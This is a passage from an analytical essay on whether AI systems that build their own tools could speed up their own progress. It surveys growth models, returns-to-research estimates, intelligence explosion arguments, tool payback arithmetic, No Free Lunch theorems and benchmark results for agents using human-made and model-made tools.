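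In the basic version, this process produced a circuit that adds four-digit binary numbers within 250,000 steps. Arthur and Polak then cut the list to needs that lead up to addition, and the computer produced a circuit that adds eight-digit numbers within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions for a circuit with that many inputs and outputs, and only one is correct addition. The computer would have had no realistic chance of finding it by trying functions at random, but it got there by making simpler circuits first. Arthur adds in *An Experiment in Evolution* that long stretches in which very little happened would end in a burst of new circuits. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry, might appear after 32,000 steps, with adders for two-, three- and four-digit numbers fairly soon afterwards.

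When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the list of needs, the computer failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. It could still have built a full adder by chance, but nothing on the list would have made it keep one. The computer also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size.

A larger stock of tools helps a lot if it contains the right stepping stones. Arthur and Polak supplied these in advance by writing the list of needs, knowing that full adders lead to bigger adders. An AI that makes tools for an unsolved problem would have to work out for itself which half-useful tools to keep. It couldn't avoid that choice by pursuing every need it could think of, because with the original broad list some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a four-digit adder. Some complex needs went unmet no matter how many circuits the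 computer had.

### If every combination counts

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's "theory of the adjacent possible" is that the things that exist now limit what can appear next. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation that turns this into a count:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of things that exist at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that become obsolete at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M. The sum covers all combinations of two or more things, and α_i is the share of combinations of size i that produce something new.

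If every combination produces something and nothing becomes obsolete, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38. Growth is this fast because each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations. Each addition therefore takes at most half as long as the one before, like the doublings in dA/dt = 0.1A². M never becomes infinite in the equation above, because each step adds a finite number, but it does in any version where time runs continuously. Lowering the share of combinations that work only delays the explosion. Starting from two things, it comes after 85 steps if 1% of combinations work and after 7,800 steps if 0.01% do.

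In another version, things mostly improve one at a time and combinations are rare. The example Cortês and colleagues give grows by 1% a step for about 200 steps, in an almost perfect exponential curve, and then explodes with no earlier sign in the curve. If invention works like this, we can infer little about future growth from a long record of steady growth.

Obsolescence hardly ever keeps this growth under control in the TAP equation. With two things at the start and 1% of combinations working, the critical rate of obsolescence is 0.5% a step. At a rate of 1%, everything eventually disappears. At 0.4%, the explosion is delayed from step 85 to step 167, and even at 0.4999% it happens by step 686.

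Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, model a different kind of ageing and get a very different result. If any two inventions can combine, the number of inventions N follows dN/dt = μN², where μ is a rate of combination, and N becomes infinite in a finite time (a singularity). But if an invention becomes exponentially less likely to find a new use as newer ones accumulate, only a roughly fixed number of recent inventions are usable at any time. The number of usable pairs then stops rising, and new inventions eventually arrive at a constant rate. If old inventions fall out of use more gradually, a singularity is still possible.

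The two papers reach different conclusions because obsolescence has a different cause in each model. In the TAP equation, a fixed share of items expires at each step, so invention can add items faster than they expire. In the model that Solé and colleagues use, every new invention pushes older ones out of use, so faster invention also makes tools obsolete faster. Software seems closer to the second case, at least when a new program replaces an old one instead of adding to it.

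Neither model has much evidence behind it. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the TAP equation roughly describes the growing complexity of tools over about two and a half million years, as well as that of molecules and living species. But many histories could fit a pattern as loose as a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. Solé and colleagues fitted their simplest equation to the number of US patents filed since 1980, and the curve went to infinity in 2027. Across the full record since 1835, however, the growth exponent was about 1 in the first period, 1/2 in the second and 2 in the last. They acknowledge that it is difficult to decide which years to use. The TAP equation also leaves out the cost of testing, which was the limit in Weitzman's model. Cortês and colleagues mention a version with a limited number of inventors but leave it for future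 work.

### More researchers for each doubling

Chips are the best-known case of tools getting harder to invent. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that the regular doubling of chip density requires more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, despite having far better computers. Moore's law didn't accelerate partly because better design tools alone didn't make up for the rising difficulty. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity across the industries, products and firms they studied.

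Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) disagree with this conclusion in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They found that American companies get more patents from each unit of research than they used to, but grow more slowly for a given growth in patents. If they are right, companies still find new ideas as easily as before, and something else is holding back growth. However, a patent can cover a breakthrough or a tiny change, so a steady supply of patents doesn't show that each one adds as much as it once did. If each new tool likewise added less to an AI's ability, the AI would face diminishing returns even if it kept inventing tools at the same rate.

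Ord uses an equation from growth economics that separates the effects involved:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The proportional growth rate of technology is δ L^λ A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, such as chip density, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as technology improves.

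For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of L then goes with λ/β doublings of A, and λ/β is the returns ratio. For chips, the 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, and density doubled about twenty times over roughly forty years. So the returns ratio was somewhere near 5, even though ideas for better chips clearly got much harder to find. People often cite the 18-fold figure to show that research is running dry, but each doubling of effort still came with about five doublings of density.

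### When the researchers are software

A returns ratio of 5 didn't lead to runaway growth in chips because a denser chip doesn't turn into more engineers. AI researchers could be different. Suppose AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses its computers. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

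dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where the returns exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns ratio is above 1.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the exponent is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, the first doubling takes about 6.5 years, each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at year 50. If β is 0.7 instead, with the same starting value and initial growth rate, the exponent is 0.8. The first doubling then takes 7.4 years, and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. At year 40, A is 3,125 in the first case and about 19 in the second. With a constant number of human researchers, growth would slow in both cases, because the exponent would be 1 − β, or 0.7 and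 0.3.

Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. The model is cautious in that the AI could also work on its own intelligence if that were more productive. But it is generous in assuming that more research labour can sustain progress without more computers for experiments.

### The returns ratio for AI software

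In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researchers Eth and Davidson try to estimate the returns ratio for AI software. They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research on a fixed stock of computers. In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many fit into eight months.

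Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, so evidence that "ideas are getting harder to find" can't settle the question unless it also shows how much harder.

Forethought defines the returns ratio r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Ord also uses r, but for the returns exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, r is 1.2 by Ord's definition and about 1.7 by Forethought's. The two are easy to confuse because under both definitions, growth slows when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1.

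Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and ignore duplicated work. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought guesses that the best AI systems were improving by a similar amount each year when it wrote, with hardware and spending growing too. So progress could be quite fast at first even if it later fizzled out. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months if there were no physical limits.

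We can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing past software progress with the growth in human research effort. Computer algorithms in general typically improved by 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. These rates put r at about 4, though Forethought warns that this number is especially unreliable. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed several fields more carefully.

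| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general (rough) | 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields to cutting-edge AI. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its 90% range for r was 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't rule out a fizzle. The estimate also measures how efficiently people can train a system, whereas the model in which the number of AIs grows depends on how efficiently a trained system runs.

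Forethought then adjusts r by judgement. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, might double r because they multiply the gains from better training methods. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, which probably helped them find better software. With computing power held fixed, Forethought lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2. It concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

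That conclusion may be slightly too strong for the evidence. On a ratio scale, 1 is in the middle of the final range, and each adjustment is bigger than the gap between the image recognition estimate and 1. Someone who thought the two upward adjustments were worth 20% each, and who accepted the cut for fixed hardware, would get an r of about 1 from the same data. Still, the estimates are evidence against being sure that diminishing returns would stop an AI from speeding up its own development, because that would require r to be clearly below 1, and most of the estimates aren't. Forethought notes that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, but it sees no reason to think that the first fully automated AI researchers would already be near that point.

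Ord's 2026 paper is partly a response to models like this. He doubts that a returns ratio (r) above 1 would lead to a singularity, because each round of improvement takes time, but he doesn't offer a new estimate of r. If he is right, r above 1 could still mean a period of accelerating progress, which for most practical purposes is the more important part of Forethought's claim.

### Returns from a better mind

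I. J. Good's original argument was about better designers, not a larger number of equally good ones. The central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much a mind gains each time it uses its intelligence to improve itself, then uses the improved intelligence to do so again. Yudkowsky calls these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He introduces the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each stage raised k, and the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value. Then a tiny further increase brought k to 1.0006, and the level kept growing instead of settling. It doubled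 every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

Yudkowsky sets out three views of AI in these terms. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most difficult problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in w units of work gains only about log(w). If w is a million, the gain is 13.8, and reinvesting that gain raises the next result by only about 0.00001. In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth as it takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky associates this view with Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

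The argument that growth will peter out is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how ability is measured. A chess program may need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so in that case the program's strength on the underlying scale rises as a power of computing. That is an ordinary return, and it may or may not be enough to sustain growth.

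Yudkowsky's main argument for an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence apparently didn't become exponentially harder to find. An AI could also use its gains to improve its own mind, which people never could, so he concludes that its growth curve should be far steeper than the human one.

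In the terms of the research equation, this is an argument that β is small for improvements to minds. Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified", though he thinks a longer analysis supports much the same conclusion. The argument makes a hard ceiling just above human intelligence less believable. But we can't calculate β from the length of the intervals without also knowing how large each evolutionary gain was on some scale. If each interval added the same amount of ability, the record would show linear growth under steady selection, which corresponds to β = 1 in the equation. Since λ can't be more than 1, the returns ratio would then be at most 1, and an AI with the same returns wouldn't accelerate. If each interval multiplied ability by the same factor, β would be close to zero and growth would accelerate strongly.

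## When is a specialised tool worth what it costs to build?

Even if new tools stay easy to invent, a tool is worth building only when it saves more work than it takes to build. That depends mostly on how often the same kind of problem comes up.

In *What is a Tool?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth calls something a tool if it makes a cluster of similar gaps in people's plans easier to fill. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas might choose the main roads in advance but not the exits or petrol stops, expecting to work those out easily on the way. Different plans often have similar gaps. Many repair jobs, for example, require removing a screw, a step people rarely think about beforehand, and a screwdriver makes that step easier. Wentworth thinks the account also works for things like proof techniques in mathematics.

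This only works if the gaps are mostly independent of one another. Where the driver stops for petrol hardly affects which exit they take. Likewise, a screwdriver has to work on many different objects without interfering with the rest of the job. One that shot flames out of its back would be useless for building wooden houses. Wentworth concedes that some subproblems don't fit any cluster, and that some clusters may never get a tool.

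One reader objected that people who had never seen a screwdriver wouldn't leave a tight screw for later, because they would have no idea how to remove it. That seems right, and it suggests that tools partly create the gaps they fill. Wentworth similarly notes that people who own a screwdriver make more plans that involve screws. These plans can contain new kinds of gap, which may require further tools. So a tool-maker that looks only at how often a problem came up in the past may underestimate how much it would use the tool.

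### The payback condition

A tool pays for itself if

n × s > D + B + T + U + F

where n is the number of uses and s is the saving per use. The costs are for designing the tool (D), building it (B), testing it (T), keeping it working (U) and finding it again each time a suitable problem comes up (F). The saving can include the benefit of handing work to a cheaper system, as when one AI model writes a tool and a smaller model uses it.

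Suppose the cooling AI spends 300 minutes designing, building and testing its heat program, and another 60 minutes keeping it up to date. Each use saves five minutes of calculation, but the AI spends one minute finding the program and checking that it suits the problem, so the net saving is four minutes. After 90 uses, the program has saved the 360 minutes spent on it.

A larger example, with invented numbers, shows how many tools are worth building. In this example, an AI will face a million problems of 10,000 kinds. The frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k, so the second most common kind comes up half as often as the first, and the 100th comes up 1/100 as often. Each tool handles one kind, requires 100 minutes of work in total and saves one minute per use.

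The most common kind of problem comes up about 102,000 times, so its tool saves roughly a thousand times what it takes to build. The k-th most common kind comes up about 102,000/k times, so a tool saves at least as much as it takes to build for about the first 1,020 kinds. Those tools cover 77% of the problems, and the other 9,000 or so kinds make up the remaining 23%.

If the AI could build tools in half the time, about twice as many would be worth building, but together they would cover only 84% of the problems, because the extra tools are all for rare kinds of problem. Each further halving would add another seven percentage points, until a tool took about ten minutes to build and it was worth building one for every kind of problem.

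Changing other assumptions can make a much bigger difference. The net saving in this table is the total saving minus the resources the AI spent on its tools.

| Assumption | Tools worth building | Problems covered | Net saving per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,021 | 77% | 40 seconds |
| Tools cost half as much | 2,043 | 84% | 44 seconds |
| Finding a tool takes 30 seconds per use | 510 | 70% | 18 seconds |
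| Tools save two minutes per use | 2,043 | 84% | 88 seconds |
| Ten times as many problems of the same kinds | 10,000 | 100% | 54 seconds |
| Ten times as many problems and kinds | 8,271 | 79% | 43 seconds |

Halving the time it takes to build tools gains four seconds per problem, while spending 30 seconds to find the right tool loses 22, because the AI builds a tool once but has to find it every time it uses it. If finding takes longer as the collection grows, each new tool also makes the others slower to use, an effect that researchers have measured in AI agents with large tool libraries.

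Doubling the effort a tool saves per use makes the same tools worth building as halving the effort needed to build them, because only the ratio of the two matters. But doubling the saving also increases the benefit from every common tool, so the net saving more than doubles. Having more problems of the same kinds helps too, because a tool takes the same effort to build however often the AI uses it. Many copies of an AI that share their tools could therefore benefit from building tools that wouldn't be worth building for a single copy.

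If new kinds of problem keep appearing as the work grows, the AI can keep building tools forever. In the last row of the table it has about eight times as many tools as in the first, but it saves only three more seconds per problem. So its ability doesn't necessarily grow with the number of tools it has.

### Tools that make other tools cheaper

Making tools involves recurring problems too. An AI that plans to build 1,021 tools has to test each one, so a program that saves 20 minutes per test would save more than 20,000 minutes in total. In the illustration, a tool that halved the time needed to make all the others would save about 71,000 minutes. It would be worth building even if it took as long to make as 700 ordinary tools.

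A second halving saves about as much time as the first, and so does a third. By then the AI has a tool for nearly every kind of problem, and the next three halvings save about 60,000, 31,000 and 16,000 minutes. These savings soon shrink in the same way as Walsh's halving series. However quick tools become to build, they can't save more than one minute per problem.

Suppose each problem takes two minutes without a tool. With the original 1,021 tools, and counting the time spent making them, the AI works about 1.5 times as fast as it would without any. If it had a tool for every kind of problem and making them took no time, it would work twice as fast. To improve further, it would need tools that save nearly all of the two minutes, or tools for problems it couldn't solve before. Faster tool-making can lead to either of these, but it doesn't guarantee them.

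The illustration also assumes that the AI knows in advance how often each kind of problem will come up, but it can do fairly well without knowing this. Suppose it waits until a kind has come up 100 times before building the tool. By then it has lost 100 minutes by working without the tool, which is as long as the tool takes to build. So the AI never spends more than twice the time it would have spent with perfect foresight, and in this case it still gets about 85% of the best possible net saving. It does have to recognise that the problems are of the same kind, which can be hard when they look different.

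When having a tool leads an AI to use it more often, the extra uses save less time than the original ones. The 2,000th kind of step comes up only 51 times, too few to justify building a tool. If having the tool led the AI to choose plans with that step three times as often, it would use the tool 153 times. But each of the 102 extra uses would save less than a minute, because without the tool the AI would have picked another plan that it judged quicker than doing the step by hand. If each extra use saves half a minute, the tool barely saves as much time as it takes to build.

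### No free lunch

A narrow tool can beat a general one because its maker can build in knowledge about one kind of problem. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that a search method can't outperform others unless it is matched to the problems it's used on.

The theorem is about searching for a good candidate, such as a design for a cooling channel. X is a finite set of candidates and F is the set of all possible ways to give each candidate one of a finite number of scores. A search method tests one new candidate at a time, never repeats a test, and learns nothing except the scores. In the form that Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give, the theorem covers any two methods a and b, any number of tests m up to the size of X, any performance measure c and any value k:

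Σ δ(k, c(S(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(S(f, m, b)))

The sums run over every f in F. S(f, m, a) is the list of scores that method a gets in its first m tests on problem f, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation means that both methods reach any given level of performance on the same number of problems, so they do equally well on average if every problem in F is equally likely.

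Suppose there are four channel layouts and each either passes or fails, which gives 16 possible patterns. Any method will find a passing layout within two tests in exactly 12 of those patterns, whichever layouts it tries and however it uses the first result. Wolpert and Macready conclude that a method that beats random testing on some problems must do worse than random testing on the rest.

In the 2017 essay discussed earlier, Chollet used this theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. But in most of the problems in F, knowing one candidate's score doesn't help predict any other's. If nine out of a million candidates work, finding one in such a problem takes 100,000 tests on average. In real design problems, though, similar candidates tend to score similarly. For example, a channel 0.50 millimetres wide cools about as well as one 0.51 millimetres wide.

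Igel and Toussaint show that, for a smaller set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. Shuffling the scores of different channel widths would destroy the similarity between neighbouring widths, so the theorem doesn't apply there. With four layouts that each pass or fail, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems meet the condition, and the share falls extremely fast as the number of candidates grows.

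In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) accepts that real problems aren't all equally likely, but argues that this doesn't tell us which method to use. A method does well only if it suits the problems that actually come up. He imagines a scientist who tests several learning algorithms and then deliberately uses the one that did worst. On average across all possible problems, this works as well as using the best one. Although nobody would do this in practice, Wolpert says we have yet to formally state the assumption about the world that makes it a bad idea.

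Even if the world tends to be simple, that alone doesn't help a search method much. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, suppose that a random computer program generates each problem, so problems with short descriptions are more likely. They prove that some search methods then beat others, but that no method a computer can run does much better than random testing. This is because some simple problems are still very hard to search. If one candidate works and all the others fail equally badly, the problem is easy to describe, but a failed test gives almost no clue about where to look next.

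Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, are more optimistic about learning from data. They measure the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most about one in a thousand random strings of 1s and 0s can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string, but many real datasets can be compressed a great deal. They also arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still did much better than chance.

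Wolpert had already objected that arguments of this type merely assume that simple problems are more likely. He is right that mathematics alone can't prove this assumption, but the results with real data are evidence for it, and a tool-maker only has to deal with the world it is in. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how capable a tool-maker can become, though it does explain why an AI has to learn about its problems before it can make good tools for them.

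### Many narrow tools or a few general ones

A general method may do almost as well as a specialised one on the problem the specialised one was built for. In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky compares several rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a chance of (h + 1)/(N + 2) after h heads in N flips. After 100 flips, that is 72.5% if the first coin has landed heads 73 times, and 7.8% if the second has landed heads 7 times. Laplace's rule is therefore only slightly worse on the first coin, mostly during the early flips, and far better on the second. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated.

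Whether the cooling AI should make one general tool or many narrow ones depends on how closely the general tool matches the narrow ones' performance. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that a general tool takes 100,000 minutes to build, about as long as all 1,021 narrow tools together. It saves some time on every problem, and a narrow tool can still raise the saving to a full minute.

| Saving from the general tool | Narrow tools still worth adding | Net saving per problem |
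|---|---|---|
| No general tool | 1,021 | 40 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 510 | 42 seconds |
| 48 seconds | 204 | 48 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 54 seconds |

If the general tool performs half as well as the narrow tools, it is barely worth building. As it improves, fewer narrow tools are worth building. It also works on new kinds of problem from the start, while a narrow tool is worth building only after enough problems of its kind have come up.

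AI research has moved in this direction. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers used to design separate methods for tasks such as recognising images and sorting text, then replaced them with a few neural network designs. One of these, the transformer, can now handle all the tasks they list. They also find that a system can choose among many learning methods by testing each on data held back from training, with little loss of accuracy. A general system could therefore include specialised tools and choose the right one itself, though choosing would still take computation.

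Specialised tools are still useful. The transformer is a general design, but each network has to learn its task from data. When one kind of problem comes up millions of times, saving even a few seconds on each can justify a dedicated tool.

### When the parts of a design depend on one another

A specialised tool often performs well because its maker fits it closely to its surroundings. The cooling AI could speed up its heat program by writing it for one particular cutting machine, but it would then have to revise the program whenever it changed the machine. These revisions make the program more work to maintain and can slow later improvement.

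McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, have a simple model of this. A design consists of several parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part affects the costs of d parts, including the part itself. At each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random, draws new random costs for all d parts, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. After t attempts, the cost of the whole design is approximately

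c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part and t₀ sets how long the slow start lasts. In the long run, halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. If γ = 1, that means twice as many attempts when the parts are independent (d = 1), eight times as many when d = 3, and 1,024 times as many when d = 10.

Linked parts improve slowly because several new costs have to be low at the same time. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a single part costs 0.1, one attempt in ten will give a lower cost. If three linked parts cost 0.1 each, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 222 attempts.

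The number of parts in a design doesn't affect its long-run rate of improvement, provided that each change affects the same number of parts. A design with a thousand parts eventually improves as fast as one with ten, although it has a longer slow start. If some changes affect more parts than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole design improves. In one seven-part design that McNerney and colleagues simulated, four parts were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, a single part was much slower than the rest, and the cost stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops.

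This model can be written in the form of the research equation that Ord uses. If ability A is defined as 1/c, so that halving the cost doubles ability, the model gives dA/dt = KA^(1−γd) in the long run, where K is a constant. Here γd corresponds to β, the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find. If a tool-maker ran on the design it was improving and made attempts at a speed proportional to A, the returns exponent would be 2 − γd, and growth would accelerate only if γd were below 1.

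Studies of manufacturing often find that costs fall by about 20% each time the total number of items produced doubles. McNerney and colleagues point out that this corresponds to γd of about 3, if production is a fair stand-in for attempts at improvement. The returns exponent would then be −1, and ability would grow only as the square root of time, even with the tool-maker running on its own design. But γd isn't about 3 for every technology, since the returns ratio of about 5 for computer chips would correspond to γd of about 0.2.

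An inventor can speed up improvement by making the parts less dependent on one another, even if this makes the first version worse. Suppose a tightly fitted design starts at a cost of 1 with d = 3, and a looser one starts at a cost of 2 with d = 2, in units where γ and t₀ are both 1. The looser design catches up after about 63 attempts, and after a million it costs a fifth as much as the tight one. The cooling AI might therefore connect its heat program to the cutting machine through a standard file format, even if a direct connection would be faster. If the AI planned only a few improvements, the direct connection would be better.

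McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the random search in their model is crude. An intelligent designer would use science and past experience to choose what to try, and would sometimes redesign the whole system, while their model keeps the links between parts fixed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes a related criticism, that this model and similar ones leave out the exchange between science and technology. An AI that understood why its designs worked could probably do much better than the formula predicts. But it would still have to deal with the links between parts, because improving one part can make another worse.

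### When the tool-maker runs out of ideas for improvement

So far we have assumed that the tool-maker always knows what to try next. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) consider what happens when it doesn't, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for our minds. They define a tool as something that raises the chance of success relative to its cost, for any given amount of effort.

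In each round of their basic model, a worker notices an opportunity for improvement with probability g. The worker then gains M on average, after subtracting the cost of the effort. The first time the worker fails to notice an opportunity, the process ends. The expected total gain is

V = gM/(1 − g)

If g is 0.9, the worker makes nine improvements on average and gains 9M in total. A tool that doubles M doubles the total, but raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 11, to 99M.

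The difference is smaller if later gains are worth less. In the general model, V = g₀M/(1 − δg), where g₀ is the chance of noticing the first opportunity and δ is the value of a gain one round later relative to the same gain now. If δ is 0.95 and g₀ equals g, raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 increases V from about 6.2M to 16.6M, a factor of 2.7. In either version, the value of a tool is the expected number of opportunities, with later ones counting for less, times the increase in M. This product is the left-hand side of the payback condition, where n depends on how good the worker is at noticing what to improve.

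A tool can also save effort without improving the results. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, a worker with a better tool cuts back on effort so much that the chance of success is unchanged. A tool-maker in this position becomes more capable only if it puts the saved effort to good use elsewhere. A better tool also helps little if the worker doesn't know how to act on its results, as when a physician can diagnose a disease more accurately but can't treat it.

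Agrawal and colleagues assume that opportunities get harder to notice over time. If the chance of noticing one after t rounds is e^(−0.1t), the worker makes about four improvements on average. The worker would average eight only if that chance fell four times as slowly, as e^(−0.025t). So even skill at noticing opportunities has diminishing returns in this version.

The assumption that matters most for a tool-maker is that tools help carry out improvements but don't help find them. Agrawal and colleagues mention in a footnote that a tool might do both. For example, the cooling AI's heat program could show which part of a metal block gets hottest, and therefore where to improve it next.

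If each new tool made opportunities easier to notice, the process might never end. Suppose the chance of missing an opportunity is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The tool-maker is still certain to stop eventually. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, it has a 50% chance of never stopping. Even then, its growth in ability would not accelerate, because in the model each improvement adds the same amount.

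## Do AI agents become more capable by writing their own tools?

AI agents have written their own tools since at least 2023, so we can now measure some things that were assumptions in the models so far, such as how often an agent reuses a tool. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads the state of a task, takes an action and sees the result. The model's own abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Writing a tool normally adds a program to the agent's files without changing the weights.

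Suppose the cooling AI has worked out how hot a copper block 10 millimetres thick will get. To turn this into a tool, it rewrites the calculation as a program that accepts any metal and any thickness. It runs the program on blocks whose temperatures it already knows, and if an answer is wrong, it reads the error and repairs the code. Once the program passes, the AI stores it with a name and a short description of its inputs and outputs. When a new problem arrives, a search program compares it with the stored descriptions and adds the closest matches to the text the model reads before it acts. If the heat program is among them, the model can run it, copy parts of it or ignore it.

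Two systems from 2023 set this pattern. In LATM ("large language models as tool makers"), GPT-4 used a few worked examples to write tools for a weaker model (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*). In Voyager, GPT-4 played the game Minecraft, set itself goals, wrote code to reach them and kept the scripts that worked. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) points out that GPT-4 already knew Minecraft from its training, so it didn't have to discover, for example, that zombies drop rotten flesh. Voyager's growing collection of scripts is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work out what tools it needs in an unfamiliar environment.

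### Tools from people and tools from models

Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested five language models on websites, with and without tools. A web agent normally clicks and types as a person would, and it has to decide on each click separately. A tool can replace a series of clicks. For example, one tool sorts a page of search results by changing the web address, so the agent doesn't have to find the sorting menu.

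The tools came from three existing frameworks, software that connects a model to a browser. Hybrid-Agent uses interfaces that people wrote, an average of 437 per website. SkillWeaver has 88 per website, which GPT-4o produced by setting itself practice tasks and saving what worked. WALT has only eight, for simpler functions such as searching and sorting. GPT-5-mini probably wrote those, since it is the default in WALT's code. The main set of tasks, WebArena, uses imitations of a shop, the shop's admin pages, a code-hosting site, a forum and a map. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, first without tools and then with them.

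| Model | Human-made tools (Hybrid-Agent) | GPT-5-mini's tools (WALT) | GPT-4o's tools (SkillWeaver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |

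Human-made tools raised every model's score by at least 12 points on the first set of tasks and by 3 to 8 points on VisualWebArena, a second set that involves images. Tools made by models helped much less, and GPT-5 scored slightly lower with them in both frameworks.

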